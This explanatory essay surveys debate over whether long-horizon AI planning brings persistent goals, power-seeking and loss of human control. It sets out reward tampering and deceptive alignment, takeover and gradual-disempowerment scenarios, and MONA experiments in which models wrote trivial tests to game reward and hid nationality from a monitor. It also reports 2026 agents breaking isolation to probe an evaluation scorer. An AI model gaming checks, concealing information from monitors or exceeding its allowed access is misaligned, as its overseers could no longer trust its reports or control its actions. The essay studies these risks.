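Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company could use AI for strategy. An AI adviser suggests a decision and explains how it would improve something the directors can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because of how thousands of possible replies would play out. The directors would have to trust it blindly and follow the strategy to the end to get any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt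 that sensible boards would do this. But boards trust people whose reasoning they can't follow if those people have been right often enough, and an AI could earn trust in the same way.

Barak and Edelman support their position with six claims:

1. Greater skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer.
2. Developers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system.
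3. An AI may be unable to improve itself without limit, because performance may depend on data and computing power as well as software.
4. In reinforcement learning, the training signal may weaken exponentially as the horizon grows.
5. Developers will train some powerful systems on short-term objectives.
6. Such a system will reliably acquire a long-term goal only if the goal is connected with its short-term objective.

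The claim about extracting modules has little support so far. Edelman conceded in a reply to critics that extracting them would probably be extremely hard. The limit on self-improvement affects how quickly AI could become powerful more than how far ahead it would plan. Most of the argument therefore rests on the value of foresight and on how developers train AI.

### Whether foresight pays in a chaotic world

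The case for diminishing returns starts with weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple rules a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until they do no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think that economies and politics behave similarly, because they contain many hard-to-predict people who react to one another. They claim only that small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes, not that these systems meet the formal definition of chaos.

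A simple model shows why extra skill would then buy little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. If the error starts at *e*, the forecast is useful for this many days:

T = 2 · log₂(1/e)

A forecaster with a starting error of 1/32 can predict ten days ahead. Halving the error to 1/64 adds only two days. Predicting twenty days ahead requires a starting error of 1/1,024, which is 32 times smaller, and the next ten days require another 32-fold improvement. An AI with far better data and reasoning than any person might therefore predict only a little further ahead.

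The computer scientist Vanessa Kosoy disputed the comparison in a comment on the essay. Chaotic systems confined to fixed bounds, such as the weather, lose all trace of their starting point. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so an early advantage can last and even compound. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 8% a year while the other grows by 7%, the first will be about 59% larger after fifty years, and its managers don't need to predict sales in any particular week to achieve this.

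Barak answered that the predictable part of such a system usually follows a simple trend, and that the rest is noise. He argued that humans can already understand strategies like "grow a little faster than your rival". Kosoy replied that many processes run at once on different timescales, so a planner can begin with the slowest and work backwards to what it should do today. Their disagreement depends on whether the slow processes contain opportunities that only a superior mind would notice. Weather forecasts cannot settle this because they involve prediction without planning.

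Critics also pointed out that a small lead can decide a conflict. An army may win a battle because it can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a brief break in the storms over the English Channel. German forecasters missed it, and Field Marshal Rommel was at home in Germany when the Allies landed in Normandy. So even if a 32-fold improvement in accuracy extends a forecast by only a few days, those days could matter a great deal.

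The Allies owed much of that lead to better observations from the Atlantic, which fits Barak and Edelman's picture of people winning with good instruments. If a short-term AI can give human generals the same forecast that a rival AI has, the rival gains nothing from its foresight. It keeps an advantage only if its plans depend on something its opponents can't learn from their tools, or if they take too long to act on what they learn.

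Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about social manipulation. They remark that superior intelligence is little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone. This is weak evidence about persuading people, who respond to arguments, promises and threats that mean nothing to a dog. Kosoy added that manipulation has had enormous effects throughout history. Manipulation doesn't require a long-range plan either, since a phone scam can succeed in one conversation.

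### What executives' test scores show

To test their claim on people, Barak and Edelman looked at the army entrance test scores of Swedish men in different occupations. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
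| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors and economists outscore the executives of large firms on cognitive tests, although executives earn more and make decisions with longer horizons. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

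These data could never have shown that. Three standard deviations above average would be a score of 11, and the scale stops at 9, so no country could have passed the test, however intelligent the people running it.

Averages across occupations are also weak evidence of how much ability helps within one. Medical schools select for exam results, while boards also consider experience, contacts and character. It is more informative to compare executives with each other, and their scores rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7. "Are CEOs Born Leaders?", another study of the Swedish data cited by a commenter on the forum, found that executives with higher scores tend to run larger firms and earn more, though the effect is modest. Larger firms may simply attract abler candidates, so this does not prove that ability improves executives' decisions.

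The range of human ability is narrow compared with the possible range for AI. Even if moving from the 80th to the 88th percentile made no difference to a chief executive, we would not know what a mind that could read every contract in the firm would achieve. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He said good evidence on intelligence and long-term strategy is very hard to find, and that this was a major reason he was uncertain. He also suggested that an executive might get most of the benefit of greater intelligence from short-term AI tools.

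### Why distant rewards are hard to learn from

The claim about training signals has a firmer mathematical basis. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The AI will reach the reward in 60% of ten-step attempts but in only about one in 28,500 two-hundred-step attempts. Nearly all its attempts at long tasks will fail, and the AI cannot tell from a failure which step caused it.

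Barak and Edelman note that chess avoids much of this difficulty because the program has few legal moves and can return to any earlier position to try another move. A company can't return to an earlier date and make a different investment.

Developers can give rewards sooner. When OpenAI trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experts about 24,000 actions, it rewarded the agent for each item needed along the way. This works when people already know the steps, but it helps less with an untried strategy, because nobody knows which intermediate results deserve a reward.

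Starting from a more capable model helps too. If the AI avoids a dead end at each step 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, it completes 82% of 200-step attempts, which gives it many successes to learn from. Training on short tasks can therefore prepare a system for longer ones. Language models also learn about slow processes, such as wars and business cycles, by predicting the next word of texts that describe them.

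Several of the essay's premises about training no longer hold. In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, and Barak and Edelman could reasonably say that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have made reinforcement learning central to how models learn to reason and use tools. They can reward a model for the result of a whole programming task instead of for each word. They can also copy a software environment thousands of times and restore it after every mistake, so starting again is largely no longer difficult in programming, the field where agents now complete tasks of many hours.

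Other premises remain more plausible. Models still begin by learning to predict text, and no developer can run thousands of training episodes that each last ten years. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore still stronger for running a country than for writing software. For tasks between those extremes, the length of a training episode may matter a good deal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that episode length and deliberate training for long-horizon tasks both affect how likely a model is to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode.

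### How short-term training could produce long-term goals

Finally, Barak and Edelman claim that a long-term goal won't reliably emerge from a short-term objective unless the two are connected. They see no basis for the worry that an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work would write one bad test, accepting a low reward for it so that it could pass easily from then on. Training rewards each task separately, they argue, so the AI never learns to give up reward on one task to gain it on another.

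Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied in a long comment that developers could create the missing connection by accident. He agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, but described a way for those decisions to go wrong:

1. A firm trains an AI to write code, and rewards it according to what users report and what the logs show in the first hour after release.
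2. The AI learns that it can also earn reward by hiding faults, faking logs or suppressing complaints.
3. Weeks later, the firm discovers some of this tampering and trains the AI not to do it.
4. The AI learns either to stop tampering or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later.

An AI that takes the second course has to care about what investigators might find in a few weeks. Nobody wanted it to look that far ahead, but the correction rewarded it for doing so. If the firm keeps extending its checks, the AI's planning horizon may keep getting longer.

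Selection alone could have the same effect. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 950 have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 50 have long-term goals and behave well for now. If each round of checks catches and removes half of the remaining tamperers, about 30 are left after five rounds, along with all 50 long-term systems. The share with long-term goals has risen from 5% to 63%, although no system has changed its goals. This example leaves out honest systems with short-term goals, which would also pass every check. The outcome depends on how common they are at the start, and nobody has measured that.

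Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. Some tampering has since happened. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to METR, which looks like the second step in his account, though it does not show that the model had any goal beyond the test.

Firms could avoid outcome-based rewards by having people judge an AI's code, along with its explanation, before anyone runs the code. Christiano doubted that firms would accept this limit, because running code is such a useful way to find out whether it works.

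Edelman mainly objected that this story requires firms to ignore a known danger. He compared a tampering AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts, which harm the employer enough that companies take costly steps to avoid them. Another commenter thought the harm would fall mostly on everyone else, as it does with carbon emissions, since each firm could train away the visible misconduct and leave its cause in place. Edelman's objection is more convincing for faults that a firm's own customers notice than for those that appear only when many firms' systems fail together.

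Christiano also raised deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other goal behaves well during training to keep training from changing that goal. Almost any long-term goal would give a model this motive, while only a narrow range of short-term goals would make it behave equally well. He put the chance of this becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes at about 25%. Edelman found the story plausible but speculative, and replied that Hypothesis 2 would require it to happen extremely consistently. That reply defends the essay's hypothesis test, but people would still have to detect and contain even a few deceptive systems. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, has argued more broadly that ability at long-horizon tasks goes together with something like wanting.

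### When the institution supplies the plan

If long-term goals are a danger, people could keep the planning for themselves and give AI only bounded tasks. A 2024 proposal to ban highly capable long-term planning agents would require something like this. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described how a society might work this way and still have the benefits of general AI.

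In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence is a growing collection of services, each of which does a defined task with limited time and resources. Some services translate documents or design parts, and others develop new services when people need them. The collection could eventually do any task that people can do, without containing a single agent that has goals for the world.

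Suppose the owners of a coffee business want to open fifty shops in five years. One AI service forecasts demand in each town and another ranks the available sites. A third drafts a lease, and a fourth, with no stake in the deal, checks it for clauses that might cause trouble later. The directors decide whether to sign. Each AI task ends within a day, but the firm is carrying out a five-year plan, which exists in its budgets, its contracts and the directors' decisions. The firm keeps track of the longer plan for these services, as a scaffold does for a model when it keeps a task list.

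Barak described a similar arrangement for software in his exchange with Christiano. One AI would write a feature that should improve some measurable result, such as page load time. Separate AIs, each with its own objective, would test and evaluate it. Christiano liked the idea but compared the managers to laypeople refereeing arguments between senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. Dividing the work makes each piece easier to check, but someone still has to notice when the combined result isn't what the firm wanted.

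A Google DeepMind training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) applies the same division of labour within a single task (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the earlier actions that led to it, including any that set up a cheat. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and its future usefulness as judged by an overseer. One of the researchers explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the AI can still try to win approval for a single step by bad means, but has no incentive to prepare a trick that will pay off several steps later.

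Farquhar and colleagues tested this with language models on two-step tasks and with simpler agents that could tamper with a sensor in a grid world. MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced, even when the overseer couldn't detect it. But because the foresight comes from the overseer, the AI may also miss good plans whose value the overseer can't see. The choice between an AI adviser and an AI chief executive involves the same trade-off.

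An AI limited to short tasks can still produce long-range plans. The researcher Sam Marks raised this problem with Edelman, describing an AI that learns to write plans that would bring long-term profit according to a predictive model. Writing the plan might take a minute, and the developer could score it immediately. Edelman replied that an AI rewarded for predicted long-term consequences was a middle case, though closer to a long-term agent. Drexler's collection would include services like this, and a board that always followed their advice would have handed them control of its strategy, even if it still signed every document itself.

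Competition pushes institutions to let AI act without human review. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI agents would displace tools that wait for human decisions, because agents act faster and can choose what information to gather. A firm that reviews every AI recommendation is better protected from errors than a rival that doesn't, but it may lose sales because it acts more slowly.

### Disruption that no system intends

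In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition of this kind could end in disaster. In his scenario, companies adopt AI management tools that recommend more profitable decisions, and gradually let them replace managers up to the chief executive. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, and their dealings become too fast and complicated for regulators to follow. People enjoy cheap goods for years. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to survive, and by then they are too entrenched for anyone to stop.

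No company in the story sets out to harm anyone. Critch attributes the result to a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one whose outcome stays much the same whichever agents carry it out. If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers and the process continues. Critch has imagined such a process ending with conditions on Earth drifting outside the range in which humans can exist.

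The management tools in his story combine language skills with planning, so the story is not quite about AI without planning. But it does separate two kinds of foresight, because a tool may plan one firm's next quarter without any tool needing a plan for the economy.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalised the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence even when they have few formal rights. If AI does the work instead, that influence weakens. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, because rulers who don't depend on taxing their citizens can more easily ignore them.

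This could happen through systems that never look more than a day ahead. Consider the wholesale trade in some country:

1. A wholesaler uses AI to set prices and agree supply contracts. Its costs fall, and the firm judges the AI each evening on that day's profit.
2. Its rivals start losing customers, so they adopt similar systems.
3. Offers now expire within seconds. Suppliers whose sales staff answer by email lose orders, so they automate as well.
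4. The number of contracts at a typical firm rises from 50 a day to 5,000. At five minutes each, a manager could check 50 in about four hours, but checking 5,000 would take 52 managers working eight-hour days. The firm reviews a small sample instead.
5. The same thing happens in other industries and many people lose their jobs. Wages used to supply 60% of the government's tax revenue and now supply 30%, with automated firms providing most of the rest.
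6. The government proposes that a person must approve every large contract. The firms warn that deliveries of food and medicine would slow down and that some of them would move abroad, and the government drops the proposal.

Each AI system did what its owner wanted each day. Their combined effect was the government's retreat, which no system predicted or tried to bring about. People made the decisive choices at every stage, and each choice was reasonable given what others had already done.

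Christiano replies that the machines in a story like Critch's must be misaligned. If an AI really served its owner's interests, it would warn the owner that the firm was helping to create a system nobody could control. In his own version, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people keep improving their checks on AI until the systems learn to deceive every sensor. He introduced it as a story in which alignment is harder, and the outcome worse, than he expects. Critch puts more weight on the failure to coordinate. In the wholesale trade, a warning would not be enough, because an owner who believed it and withdrew would go bankrupt without slowing anyone else down. But honest advice could still help owners and voters agree on a common rule before the fifth step, so the story needs both misalignment and a failure to coordinate.

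Other objections are that owners keep their legal rights and that even unemployed citizens keep their votes. Governments have taxed and broken up powerful companies before, and stock exchanges already halt trading when automated selling drives prices down too fast. Kulveit and colleagues answer that laws and votes work through institutions, and that automation could weaken several of them at once. For example, a government might rely on AI for its analysis while automated firms paid for the news that voters read.

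The chain is also a scenario rather than a forecast, since a story that sounds plausible at every step can still be unlikely. If each of the last five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance. Other sequences could lead to the same place, so the total risk might be higher. Ordinary arithmetic supports the fourth step more than the others. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano similarly notes that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for humans to understand.

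### Adapting afterwards or planning ahead

Governments could wait for disruptions like these and deal with them as they appear, or they could act in advance. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting dangerous AI becomes less practical as more developers learn to build it, so society also has to reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. They describe three kinds of measure, which act at different points:

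- Avoidance makes harmful uses less likely, for example through laws against them.
- Defence stops a harmful use from causing damage, as when a firm secures its network against AI-assisted hackers.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards through back-ups, insurance or emergency aid.

One of their examples is losing control to AI decision-makers. In the wholesale trade, avoidance could mean limiting which contracts AI may sign, defence could mean halting trading automatically when prices move strangely, and remedy could mean keeping enough trained staff and spare stock to run food deliveries by hand. The government in the sixth step had to give way because it had no such fallback.

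"Adaptation" therefore includes much work done before any harm occurs. Back-ups, for example, only help if a firm makes them before an attack. The important difference is between preparing for one predicted danger and building a general ability to cope.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour the general ability, which they call resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will take decades to absorb AI fully, as they did with electricity, giving society time to learn. They also object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in very few hands, because such policies create single points of failure and depend on predictions that may be wrong. Better security and more skilled regulators would help in almost any future.

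Barak and Edelman were writing about AI, but their argument about foresight also supports this position. If a brilliant AI can't predict politics twenty years ahead, neither can a ministry, and a detailed long-term plan for AI would soon go out of date. They too prefer defences that work against human attackers as well as AI, such as software that mathematicians have proved free of certain faults. Christiano worries that people would come to rely on AI to run those defences, and that the defending AIs might have the same faults as the attacking ones.

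Waiting also does more harm when change is faster. Christiano observes that if AI's economic impact doubles every year, it doesn't take long to go from billions of dollars to trillions. That increase takes about ten doublings, or ten years. If a legislature took three years to respond to a problem that grew at the same rate, the problem would be eight times as large when the law took effect. The same delay might hardly matter in a slow-moving industry.

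Some harms leave no time to adapt. A well-designed pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, and a cyberattack can shut down a power grid within minutes. The first such event may do too much damage for a government to wait and learn from it. The government can have good reason to act in advance without knowing when an attack will come, just as the coffee shop had good reason to open a second supplier account without knowing when it would need one.

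Gradual harms can also leave institutions unable to adapt. A government can correct a bad policy after ten years only if it still has the tax revenue, expertise and public support to do so. If automation erodes these while the problem develops, a slow disruption is not necessarily safer than a sudden one, and officials would do better to decide in advance which signs of dependence on automation should make them intervene. They could start now by measuring the share of revenue that comes from wages and the share of contracts that a person reads.

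## Whether long-horizon ability brings persistent goals

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system resisting human control. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals that people intend, worry that planning could enable such resistance. An AI that plans towards the wrong goal could foresee that people will try to correct it, and act beforehand to prevent them. To do this, it would need both the ability to do long tasks and a goal that it keeps pursuing when people want it to stop.

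### From planning to seeking power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the argument about AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
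- Strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings.

A system could have all three without being AGI. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but its model covers only the board, so it cannot represent what would happen if someone switched it off. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it writes the plan to advance its own objective.

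Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objective makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This is harmful, but the operators can correct it. The system would be much more dangerous if it also tried to stop them, or hacked into other computers to improve its calculations.

Carlsmith expects the two kinds of behaviour to go together because power is useful for almost any objective. This hypothesis is known as instrumental convergence. If a system with the three properties plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, it will therefore tend to seek power nobody meant it to have. A simple version appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding.

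Carlsmith doesn't require the objectives to be long-term, but the length of a task affects how useful power is. Suppose an AI could spend three days getting unauthorised access to extra computers, which would then double its speed. On a task that would otherwise take four days, this detour causes a day's delay, because the AI needs three days to get access and two to do the work. But the AI would finish a 30-day task in 18 days. The detour saves time on any task that would otherwise take more than six days. Power that the AI could get in minutes would save time on much shorter tasks.

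One objection is that many people plan well and don't seem hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that this is partly because power is usually hard to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

He takes more seriously the possibility that training might produce systems that never consider plans involving unauthorised power. But he thinks it would be hard to make such a system keep overlooking an option that is useful according to its own model. He also says instrumental convergence is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. In 2021 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from this kind of AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

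### Why long tasks might require something like wanting

Carlsmith assumes that the system has objectives. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that any AI good enough at long tasks will have them. His argument goes like this:

1. Long tasks in the real world, such as a large and novel engineering project, run into obstacles that nobody predicted.
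2. If each obstacle sent the AI off towards a different target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
3. An AI that succeeds reliably must therefore find a way round each obstacle and return to the same target.
4. Returning to a target whatever gets in the way is what it means to want something "in the behaviorist sense".

This definition covers only behaviour, not feelings. Soares borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

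On this view, adaptation is part of long-horizon ability. Over a plan that takes months, suppliers will go bankrupt and machines will break, and a system that cannot adapt will not finish. The argument therefore still applies if general intelligence needs only adaptation. An agent with no long-range plan would still want something in Soares's sense if it worked its way back to the same result after every disruption. It matters whether the agent changes only its methods or its goal as well, because the grid operators would have nothing to fear from an AI that dropped its goal when they objected.

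Soares also claims, with less argument, that the AI's target need not be the one it was trained on or asked to pursue. Human evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who want good food, warmth and admiring friends. For most of prehistory those wants led to children. Then people invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming to pass on their genes. An AI could similarly do well throughout training while pursuing something that was only correlated with success there.

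Soares combines the two claims to conclude that an AI trained to get around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. The conclusion depends on both claims, because persistence would make the AI more obedient if its target included obeying its operators, and the operators could correct a mistaken target if the AI gave it up easily.

### A planner that will work for any goal

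Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post. He argued that a model may be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. If it could answer the same question about Y equally well, its skill would be in predicting the results of actions, and the goal would come from whoever asked.

Suppose a coffee company asks such a model every morning how to open more shops in a town. When a landlord refuses a lease, the model suggests another site, and when the council objects, it suggests an appeal. After a year the directors change their minds and ask how to close the shops cheaply, and the model helps. For that year the company and the model together behaved as if they had the goal of opening more shops, but the model did nothing to defend that goal when the directors dropped it.

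Christiano thought the post switched between two meanings of "want". In the weaker sense, language models already wanted things, because they could suggest ways round obstacles when asked. Arguments about AI risk need a stronger sense, in which people cannot choose what the AI wants or test for it. One of Soares's defenders answered that a want is still a want if people can control it, and that whether they can see and control it is a separate question. This reply preserves the link between long tasks and persistent goals, but makes it much less alarming, because the danger then depends on whether people can see and control those goals.

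Soares had argued elsewhere that people could not take a finished plan from a model and carry it out themselves, because the world is too unpredictable for a plan to cover every possibility. If a project involves ten successive experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan has to cover 59,049 sequences of results. Somebody has to keep reasoning as the results come in. A commenter replied that people could consult the model again after each result. But this solves the problem only if they can understand the model's answers, since otherwise they might be approving steps they cannot evaluate.

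Christiano also expects a system that earns high reward in many settings to pursue reward itself, or something that reliably accompanies it, which could make its goals dangerous. He thinks this tendency grows with general competence and has no special connection with long tasks. If he is right, keeping tasks short would not remove the danger, and a model's record on short tasks is already evidence about its goals.

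### Three ways to avoid the conclusion

In a review printed below Soares's post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that long-horizon ability and goal-directed behaviour are two descriptions of the same thing. An investor who complains that AI can't run a company by itself and a worried researcher who is relieved that it has no lasting goals are talking about the same fact. Byrnes still lists three ways the outcome might not be a disaster.

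An AI might want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, as people often do. If its wish to act with integrity is stronger, it will act on that wish whenever the two conflict. Soares may still be right that long tasks are linked to persistence, but it no longer follows that the AI will resist its operators. But his claim about unintended targets applies to integrity too. Developers who train an AI to be honest may get one that values only appearing honest.

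Developers might also shape the AI's persistence so that it applies within its task but does not extend to deceiving or resisting people. Byrnes thinks this is sound in principle but doubts that the known methods are practical.

Finally, people could keep humans in the loop instead of building AI that completes long tasks on its own. This would mean accepting Soares's argument entirely. Barak and Edelman expected firms to choose something close to this, though Byrnes mentions the economic pressure against it.

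### A ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They want governments to strictly control the resources needed to build such agents, and they also propose mandatory reporting.

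Michael Cohen explained in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that a long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. His central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period. If people may one day withhold the reward, the agent can expect to collect more by taking control of its source. It can then protect that control by removing anyone who might interfere.

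Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but he wants to ban the capable ones because nobody knows how to tell which ones are harmless. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where he was a fellow, explains that to test whether an AI would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity. The AI might take a real opportunity, but a capable AI might notice a fake one and behave well until the test is over.

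Tests could become much less informative as systems get better at recognising them. Suppose that half of all systems would escape if they could, and that these systems fail a test unless they recognise it, while the rest always pass. If the dangerous systems recognise 10% of tests, about 9% of the systems that pass are dangerous. If they recognise 90%, the share rises to about 47%, barely below the original 50%. Cohen warns that researchers could therefore publish hundreds of papers showing that a test works, all based on systems too weak to recognise it.

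The argument concerns behavioural tests. If researchers could inspect a system's latent planning, they might detect that it was dangerous even if it behaved well, but they have not yet traced decisions of this kind in large models.

The ban's exact scope is unclear. The Sokoban agent learned to plan although nobody had designed it to, so a literal reading of "designed to produce plans" might exclude systems like it. The definition also doesn't specify how long a "long" horizon is. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he thinks their actions would stay roughly within human ability. But in the September 2024 interview, he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and weak reinforcement learning. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since then, which makes the exemption harder to apply.

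A regulator also has to decide when an agent is "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests listing dangerous abilities and estimating the computation needed to train a system that has them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation it does while running. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This figure doesn't include any computation the model does while running, such as searching through plans.

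Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would start with short sequences, and allow sequences of T actions once they knew that sequences of up to T − 1 were very low-risk. This limit is easier to check than a ban on planning, because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. But the number of actions is a poor guide to danger. A program that reads a thermometer a million times is harmless, while one that empties a bank account may need only a few actions. People may also approve each new sequence without looking closely, and an agent with a task list could continue the same project from one sequence to the next.

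### Training an agent not to look ahead

Developers can also leave an agent's tasks long and shorten the period over which training rewards it. This is the idea behind MONA, the Google DeepMind method in which an overseer supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of:

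reward now + γ · reward at the next step + γ² · reward at the step after that + …

MONA drops every term after the first and adds the overseer's approval:

reward now + approval of this action

The approval must come from the overseer's own prediction, without waiting to see what the action leads to.

The effect is easiest to see in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. The agent can also block the camera and then push in two boxes. Pushing in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in two in 30 steps would earn 1.70, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera loses the agent 0.01 and receives no approval, and the extra reward comes too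 late to reinforce it.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured score but better programs.

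In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances sceptically. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

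These results support Christiano's emphasis on reward. Neither language-model task had more than two steps, yet the model learned through ordinary training to prepare at one step for a reward at the next, and two steps were enough for one kind of concealment.

MONA works only if approval is independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. This requirement is inconvenient for developers because checking results is often the easiest and most accurate way to judge whether a step was useful.

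In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the perfect overseer with one that had learned from data. The table compares his best run with DeepMind's published results. The other runs mostly failed at the task.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

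The agent in the last row rarely achieved anything, so it had little chance to cheat, and its result does not show that a learned overseer is safe. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and thinks it had not learned enough, so the result does not show that such overseers make agents useless either.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took that move for a blunder until they saw how well it worked. Farquhar and colleagues think better monitoring is enough for present systems and do not recommend MONA for them. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just repeats the expected answers.

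MONA only removes an incentive, which is its most important limit for Soares's argument. An agent could still have a lasting goal from another source, such as the character its developers gave it. If MONA works as intended, the agent and its overseer together will still return to a target after every obstacle, so as a pair they want something in the behavioural sense. The overseer holds the target, as the directors of the coffee company did.

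### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

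This is good evidence that agents can pursue a target persistently and in ways their developers did not intend. The target also fits Christiano's prediction, since information about a scorer is useful to a system that has learned to seek high scores. But the same behavior is much weaker evidence of goals that outlast a task. The agents sought information about the scorer because they were being scored, and they might have stopped once the evaluation ended.

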